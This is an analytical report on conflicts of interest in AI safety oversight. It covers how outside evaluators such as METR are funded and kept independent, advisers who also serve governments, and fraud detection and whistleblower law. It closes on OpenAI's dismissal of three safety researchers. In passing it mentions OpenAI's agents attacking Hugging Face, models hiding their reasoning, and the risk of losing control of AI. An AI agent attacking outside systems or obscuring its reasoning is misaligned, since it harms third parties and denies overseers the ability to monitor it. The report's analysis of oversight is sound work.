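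The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had released a different version of the model from the one it tested in December, and Epoch used a different selection of problems and probably less computing power, so the score does not show that OpenAI cheated. But nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce the original result.

Apollo's ban on side grants would not have prevented the dispute, because OpenAI's money paid for the benchmark itself. A better contract would have let Epoch name its funder from the start, required Epoch to tell each mathematician about the funding before they contributed, and put the promise not to train on the benchmark in writing. OpenAI would have given up very little by agreeing to those terms.

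### Evaluators inside the developer

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes early pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI that involved some non-public access but no formal arrangements for an outside evaluation. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

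Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also plans two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, who currently include the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

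The terms had been in dispute days earlier. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which also carries a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

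The companies reasonably fear that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. METR's six people now know things that a competitor or a share trader would pay for, and the developer needs contract terms that forbid such payments. But two of the protections under discussion would make it harder to evaluate a company properly. Having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work would discourage staff from speaking frankly, and METR had asked for private interviews. The other proposal would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that applied to a whole organisation, it would depend on one company for access and couldn't compare safety practices across the industry. Limiting only the individuals would protect secrets with less harm to evaluations.

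According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement look more independent than it is. Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its inspectors or send them home. American law also generally bars a senior examiner from taking a paid job with the bank for a year after leaving the regulator. Evaluators who share an office with Anthropic's staff will make friends there and may be offered jobs. METR could reduce this risk by rotating people between companies and by agreeing with Anthropic on a waiting period before evaluators can work there.

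Anthropic's other evaluators have different ties. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the company and should not, for example, own its shares or receive funding from it. One of them, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services using its models. Even if Faculty's staff own no Anthropic shares, they work for a company that earns more when businesses trust Claude, which would count as impaired objectivity under American procurement rules.

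### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, including after release. Evaluators count as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reach their conclusions free of the developer's control. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer would presumably fail that test, but one that charges an occasional fee might pass.

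The requirement has gaps. Signing is voluntary, though it helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and Chinese developers had not signed. A signatory may also go without an outside evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one, and a stricter definition of independence makes that exception easier to use.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Such a register would make it easier to find out who had audited whom, but enrolment alone would not make auditors independent of their clients.

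The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 calls for independent reviews but does not explain how to carry them out, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access to models and protection from retaliation by the companies.

Evaluators have written some rules themselves. AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators, requires them to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and forbids payment that depends on results. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). People from METR, Apollo and other evaluators also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and their organisations would have more work if audits became compulsory. Legislators should hear from people outside the field before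 adopting the paper's proposals, but this conflict is no reason to reject them, since they would restrict the evaluators' own organisations too.

### Who should pay?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety. They put METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. Developers recruit from the same group. Barnes explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with them directly for staff, because judging a company's safety arguments requires people who understand the latest research. A small independent evaluator therefore needs a large income, and developers are the most obvious source.

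If developers pay evaluators directly, funding grows with the amount of testing, and the companies that create the risk bear the cost. But a developer can hire a different evaluator after a harsh report, even if the contract for that report set a fixed fee. Auditors in other fields often limit any one client to 10% or 15% of their fees. An evaluator whose clients pay equal fees would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there are not many frontier developers. It could add smaller AI companies as clients, or the limit could be higher, which Brundage and colleagues suggest may be necessary.

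Large accounting firms have thousands of other clients, so they would depend far less on any one developer. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest a large accounting firm as the simplest choice for checking whether a developer follows its own safety policy. For a more ambitious review, they would add a specialist evaluator. The accounting firm could hold the contract and pay the specialist, so that the developer could not punish the specialist directly. But many accounting firms also sell AI consulting, and would have to keep that work separate from the review.

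Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and an independent body would choose each developer's evaluator, so that the evaluator's fee would not depend on the client. The best evidence for this approach comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied the outside auditors whom factories had to hire to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

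The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the pool alone. A smoke measurement is also easier to check than a judgment about whether an AI model might deceive its users. Still, the result is much stronger evidence than exists for any funding arrangement in AI. Cost need not be an obstacle either. If five developers each spent $20 billion a year and paid 0.1% of it into a pool, they would raise $100 million annually. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

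Public funding makes evaluators independent of developers but not of politics. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, making it much larger than the private nonprofits. A government can also demand access that a charity has to request. But ministers may want a developer to build a data centre in their country, and a new government can cut the budget. Philanthropy has given METR more freedom than fees or taxes might have, but this funding depends on finding donors who stay interested and do not own shares in AI companies.

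A pool that assigns evaluators to developers looks like the best long-term arrangement, with publicly funded institutes doing the tests that involve secret information about weapons. The body that runs the pool must be able to resist the companies that finance it, since they could otherwise influence all the evaluators. Until such a pool exists, it is tolerable for developers to pay their evaluators directly if the evaluator publishes the contract's main terms and the developer agrees in advance not to drop the evaluator because of a finding. Readers should know how much of an evaluator's income comes from the company it is judging, including the value of free access to models.

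### Advisers who also serve governments

Governments need advice on AI from the same small group of experts. When Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, he resigned from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He had held no shares as a trustee, but helping to appoint one developer's directors would have conflicted with working for a government body that tested developers' models. Full-time officials can usually give up such outside roles, but part-time advisers often keep the jobs that made them useful to the government.

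The United States employs many of its outside advisers as special government employees, who are temporary staff with looser limits on outside pay and representation. They must still disclose their finances, usually in confidence, and the criminal rule on recusal applies to them. Under a general exemption for advisory committee members, a scientist employed by an AI developer may work on a testing standard that affects the whole industry, including her employer, as long as it has no special effect on that company. The exemption does not cover her shares in the developer, for which she would need a waiver or another exemption.

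Waivers can allow advisers to keep many investments in the field they advise on. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became a part-time White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and received waivers for both subjects. That November, *The New York Times* counted hundreds of investments with ties to AI that he still held. Sacks denied any conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules. Given the waivers, the newspaper's count and his statement that he followed the rules could both be accurate.

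Committee members an agency appoints as "representatives" are exempt from most of these rules. They speak for a group such as the AI industry, so no one should take their advice as independent judgement. The label suits a developer's lobbyist but would be misleading for a professor the agency chose for her own expertise, even if a developer pays part of her salary.

The EU's AI Act is stricter. Members of its scientific panel, which advises on the most capable models, must be independent of every AI provider. That rule excludes a professor who consults for one developer but would advise fairly about the others, and makes the panel harder to fill. It is still the better rule for a body that can warn regulators about a particular company's model, because a member who consulted for a developer would have to recuse themselves whenever the panel discussed that developer or one of its rivals.

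Evaluators can also work for both developers and their regulators. METR receives a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems, and the office supervises developers whose models METR tests. The two jobs mostly share the aim of accurate measurement. But if METR had told a developer that its safeguards were adequate, the same people would find it awkward to tell the regulator otherwise, so the office should ask someone else to review that model.

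## Finding hidden payments without silencing staff

Someone who takes a secret payment will not declare it or step aside from the related decision, so most of an employer's rules have no effect until somebody discovers the payment. But an employer that treats outside contacts as suspicious when looking for hidden payments can frighten staff away from contacts that are lawful, or even part of their jobs.

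### How secret payments come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, publishes a collection of fraud cases every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers in 143 countries and territories. Corruption, which the association defines as bribery, kickbacks, illegal gratuities and conflicts of interest, played a part in 45% of them. The median corruption scheme ran for 12 months before anyone detected it and cost the employer $150,000.

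Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. No other method accounted for more than 5%, although 83% of the organisations had outside auditors check their accounts. These shares cover every kind of workplace fraud, including theft, so the shares for corruption alone may differ. Auditors probably find kickbacks harder to spot than theft, because the supplier pays the employee and the employer's books show only a contract, perhaps at a reasonable price.

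Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. A bidder that loses an AI developer's contract to a worse product has good reason to complain and may know what the winner offered. But it may also complain just because it lost, so the developer should investigate a tip before drawing a conclusion.

ACFE also compared organisations that had particular controls with those that did not.

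| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Monitoring of transaction data | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
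| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

The controls may be only partly responsible for these results. Organisations that run surprise audits tend to have other controls too, and 85% of the larger organisations had a hotline, compared with 24% of those with fewer than 100 employees. ACFE's claim about training is weaker still. ACFE says employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to send a useful tip, on the grounds that 71% of those who sent one had been trained. But 67% of the organisations trained their employees. Allowing for that, trained employees were only about 1.2 times as likely to send one.

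An auditor at an AI developer could start with contracts that had no competing bid and products the company pays for but does not use. Netflix never rolled out the product it bought from VistaraIT, one of the vendors that paid Michael Kail. Somebody checking for unused software might have asked who had wanted it.

The developer can also check staff declarations against other people's records. If a software supplier lists 12 of the developer's employees as shareholders but only nine of them have declared shares in it, a compliance officer can ask the other three. They should have a chance to explain before anyone accuses them, because such lists can be wrong. When the NIH investigated its scientists' consulting, it wrongly implicated many of them.

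Investigators often also look for warning signs in behaviour. In ACFE's cases, 39% of the perpetrators lived beyond their means, but this would be hard to notice at a company where many engineers own millions of dollars of shares. An unusually close association with a vendor or customer is more relevant, and appeared in 29% of corruption cases and 17% of all cases. But ACFE collected these details only about people who had committed fraud, so the figures don't show how many honest purchasing managers are also friendly with their suppliers.

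### The arithmetic of deterrence

In the simplest model of deterrence, the expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty if caught. Suppose a supplier offers a purchasing manager a $50,000 bribe, and being caught would cost her $400,000 in unvested shares, lost salary, fines and repayment of the bribe. If she thinks the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected penalty is $40,000, so she would gain financially, on average, by taking the bribe. If she thinks the chance is above 12.5%, the expected penalty exceeds the bribe and she would do better to refuse.

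The 10% is an assumption. Nobody knows the real figure, because ACFE's data covers only schemes that somebody detected.

Raising the sanction to $600,000 would deter the purchasing manager as much as raising the chance of discovery to 15% if employers always imposed the sanctions they threaten, but they don't. ACFE found that employers dismissed 75% of ordinary employees who committed fraud but only 52% of owners and executives, 12% of whom received no punishment. Employers referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction, so about 39% of detected cases led to one. Of the employers that did not refer a case, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. If the manager expects her company to hush up half of the cases it discovers, the expected penalty at a 10% chance of discovery falls from $40,000 to $20,000.

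The threat of dismissal is a weaker deterrent for a vendor's support agent who earns $600 a month. If criminals offer him $5,000 for customers' records and dismissal would cost him six months' wages, or $3,600, he would gain $1,400 even if he were certain to be caught. To deter him, an employer needs a credible threat of prosecution.

The model leaves out honesty, shame and the fear of prison, which stop many people from even considering a bribe. It is most useful for showing employers that a mild rule they enforce may deter more than a harsh rule they don't.

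### OpenAI's reporting channels

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists bribery and other corruption among the misconduct people should report, along with conflicts of interest such as self-dealing and undisclosed activities or relationships. People can tell a manager, the compliance team, the legal department or security investigators, or use the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports in writing or by phone. Compliance staff can ask follow-up questions through the line without learning who made the report.

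The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. It checks whether the investigators have conflicts of interest before it assigns the case, and may tell the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious. Under its policy, the company promises protection from retaliation to anyone who reports in good faith, meaning with a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred. Someone who turns out to be wrong is still protected, unless she knew the report was false.

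The policy applies to contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. But it asks the "extended workforce" to go to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. A labeller whose supervisor takes money from a retailer to skew ratings would be asked to report it first to the supervisor's company, which might hide it to keep OpenAI's business. It would be better to let workers report to either company whenever the misconduct affects OpenAI's models or data. A developer should also give losing bidders a way to report, since vendors supply about one tip in nine.

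SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to give staff who manage risks an anonymous channel for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Developers must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The channel would not cover an ordinary kickback, but it might cover a bribe to hide a dangerous test result.

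### Who has legal protection

A person's protection against retaliation depends on where she works and who employs her. The table compares SB 53's whistleblower section, an older, broader section of California's Labor Code, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive.

| | SB 53 (Labor Code 1107.1) | Labor Code 1102.5 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employees | Only those responsible for assessing or managing risk | Yes | Yes |
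| Vendors' employees | No | Against the vendor, but against the developer only if it is also their employer | Yes |
| Freelance contractors | No | Generally no | Yes |
| Directors and outside advisers | Not unless they are also employees | Not unless they are also employees | Directors yes; advisers if they work as contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | A suspected breach of any state or federal law | A breach of EU law in the areas the directive covers, and more in some countries |

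Section 1102.5 is the more useful California rule for secret payments because commercial bribery is a crime in the state. It protects an engineer who has reasonable cause to believe that a supplier is paying her colleague and tells the police or a manager with authority to investigate. She does not have to show that the payment endangers anyone.

California's gap in protection for contractors and advisers is serious because they may see things employees don't. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks. Federal law fills part of the gap at listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report suspected securities, mail or wire fraud, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) the Supreme Court extended that protection to employees of a listed company's contractors. A vendor's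 employee who reports a kickback scheme at Anthropic might qualify, though lower courts have disagreed about how broadly the ruling applies.

The EU directive reaches much further down the supply chain. OpenAI notes that it covers former employees, job applicants, subcontractors, suppliers, shareholders and board members, among others. But it protects only reports about certain areas of EU law, and bribery between private companies may fall outside them. Some countries protect a wider range of reports. In Ireland, a report of any criminal offence can qualify. In January 2026, Kodama and Chen expected workers whose contracts fall under EU law to gain enforceable protection in August 2026 for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

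Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against anyone who learns something about systemic risks while working for them and tells the authorities. The wording seems to include contractors and outside evaluators.

None of these laws gives general protection for telling outsiders. Even the EU directive protects disclosure to the press or campaign groups only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

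### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI reportedly believes they shared or mishandled information. Nobody has publicly alleged that an outside party paid them.

The fullest account of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff suspected the three researchers of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their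 personal phones. Some had set their messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the same article reports. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publicly giving details.

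The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said publicly that "talking to METR" was his job. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak says he messaged Greenblatt on both OpenAI's own messaging system and Signal.

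Balesni was working on an agreement between developers to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for whistleblowers, reports that Balesni was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI that they did not believe they had gone "outside the mandates of our jobs".

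Wang says OpenAI told her she was losing her job for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dispute, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. The company had reason to worry about leaks. Days later, the FBI arrested the engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of recording OpenAI's meetings. OpenAI may have a legitimate reason to keep its evidence private, since publishing it could reveal the secrets the company was trying to protect, but that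 does not explain why it could not tell the researchers about the evidence in writing.

Whatever the truth about the dismissals, they may have made other staff more cautious. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable if staff do not know which conversation was the problem. Greenblatt had been chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and was campaigning for an industry agreement when METR hired him, so whether a message to him was part of somebody's job could depend on its subject and when it was sent. Evaluators who work inside a developer will find little if its staff avoid them.

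Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the law would not protect the disclosures OpenAI alleged. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not conclude that OpenAI was right to dismiss anyone, because he did not know what they had shared or with whom.

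His reading fits the wording of section 1102.5. But the researchers had also raised concerns inside OpenAI, Korbak about METR's access and Balesni about new model designs. They might have a claim if a court found that OpenAI had really dismissed them for those complaints. They would have to show that they had reported a suspected breach of the law, or a danger serious enough for SB 53 to cover, and had not just disagreed about policy.

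### What an employer may not forbid

A developer cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop staff from reporting crimes. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code bars employers in the state from making a rule that does this. Federal SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected crime or other breach of the law. The immunity protects contractors and consultants as well as employees, but it does not apply if they give the same secret to an evaluator.

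California law strongly protects employees' political activity, while federal law offers little protection. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the state's Labor Code forbid employers from controlling employees' political activity or threatening to fire them over it. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court read "political activity" broadly, to include supporting a cause as well as a candidate. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, according to the blogger thezvi, and signing it would probably count as political activity. No equivalent federal statute covers private companies, and the First Amendment restrains only the government.

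A developer should be careful about asking staff to declare their political donations, since a compulsory register could discourage them from giving. Asking about payments they receive is safer. If a campaign group pays a researcher to lobby for a bill, her employer has a reason unrelated to her opinions to know about the payment.

Employers have more freedom to regulate second jobs. Section 96(k) of California's Labor Code lets the state pursue lost wages for employees punished for lawful conduct outside working hours and away from the workplace. But in *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance* (2003), a state appeal court held that the section only helps employees enforce rights they already have. Another appeal court held in *Techno Lite v. Emcod* (2020) that an employer may forbid its employees to compete with it while they work there. A developer can therefore stop an engineer from working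 for a rival at weekends, but in California it generally can't stop her from joining the rival after she leaves. A ban on all outside work would be harder to defend, particularly if it covered unpaid work for a political campaign or a union.

Staff can also discuss their working conditions. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union, though it excludes supervisors and independent contractors. Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code stops employers from forbidding staff to disclose information about working conditions, but does not permit staff to reveal trade secrets. Two engineers could tell a reporter that they are working 80-hour weeks before a launch, but neither law would let them explain how the new model works. The federal law also usually doesn't protect warnings about a model's danger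 to the public, unless they are connected with the employees' own working conditions.

### A narrow rule

Thezvi reports that the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and that a research leader there replied that the company "strongly agreed" with their recommendations. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. According to The Wall Street Journal, its staff should share information with METR's embedded evaluators unless it is in a listed category, such as model architectures.

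A developer could combine such a list with a separate duty to declare payments:

> Tell the compliance office within 14 days if you receive or agree to receive money, shares, a loan, paid work or a gift worth more than $50 from an organisation on List A. You may talk to anyone on List A. Do not give them information in a category on List B without written approval. One approval may cover a whole project. Nothing here limits political activity, discussion of pay and working conditions, or reports to public authorities.

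List A would name the developer's suppliers, bidders, rivals, investors and evaluators, along with foreign governments and groups that campaign on AI policy. List B would include model weights, architectures and customers' data. The $50 threshold should not apply to low-paid contractors.

An investigator can check each part of this rule without judging anyone's loyalty. If a supplier's records show a $5,000 payment to an engineer and the compliance office has no declaration, the engineer has broken the rule, even if she gave the supplier nothing in return. A researcher's weekly dinners with an evaluator would not break it. Under this rule, Korbak would have had written approval covering his work with METR, and OpenAI would have had to identify something he shared outside that approval. Wang's access to an executive's email would fall under the security policy, since it involved no outside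 party.

Before dismissing someone, the developer should tell her in writing which part of the rule she broke and let her answer. If she has recently raised a safety concern, someone outside her chain of command should review the decision, because her managers may have mixed motives. When investigators suspect a payment, they should ask for the supplier's records before asking to search an employee's phone, which may contain private messages and protected reports to the authorities.

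A rule this narrow will miss some disloyalty. An engineer might tell a rival about a plan that nobody had thought to put on List B. Unless telling the rival broke her ordinary duty of confidentiality, the developer could only add that category to the list for future cases.
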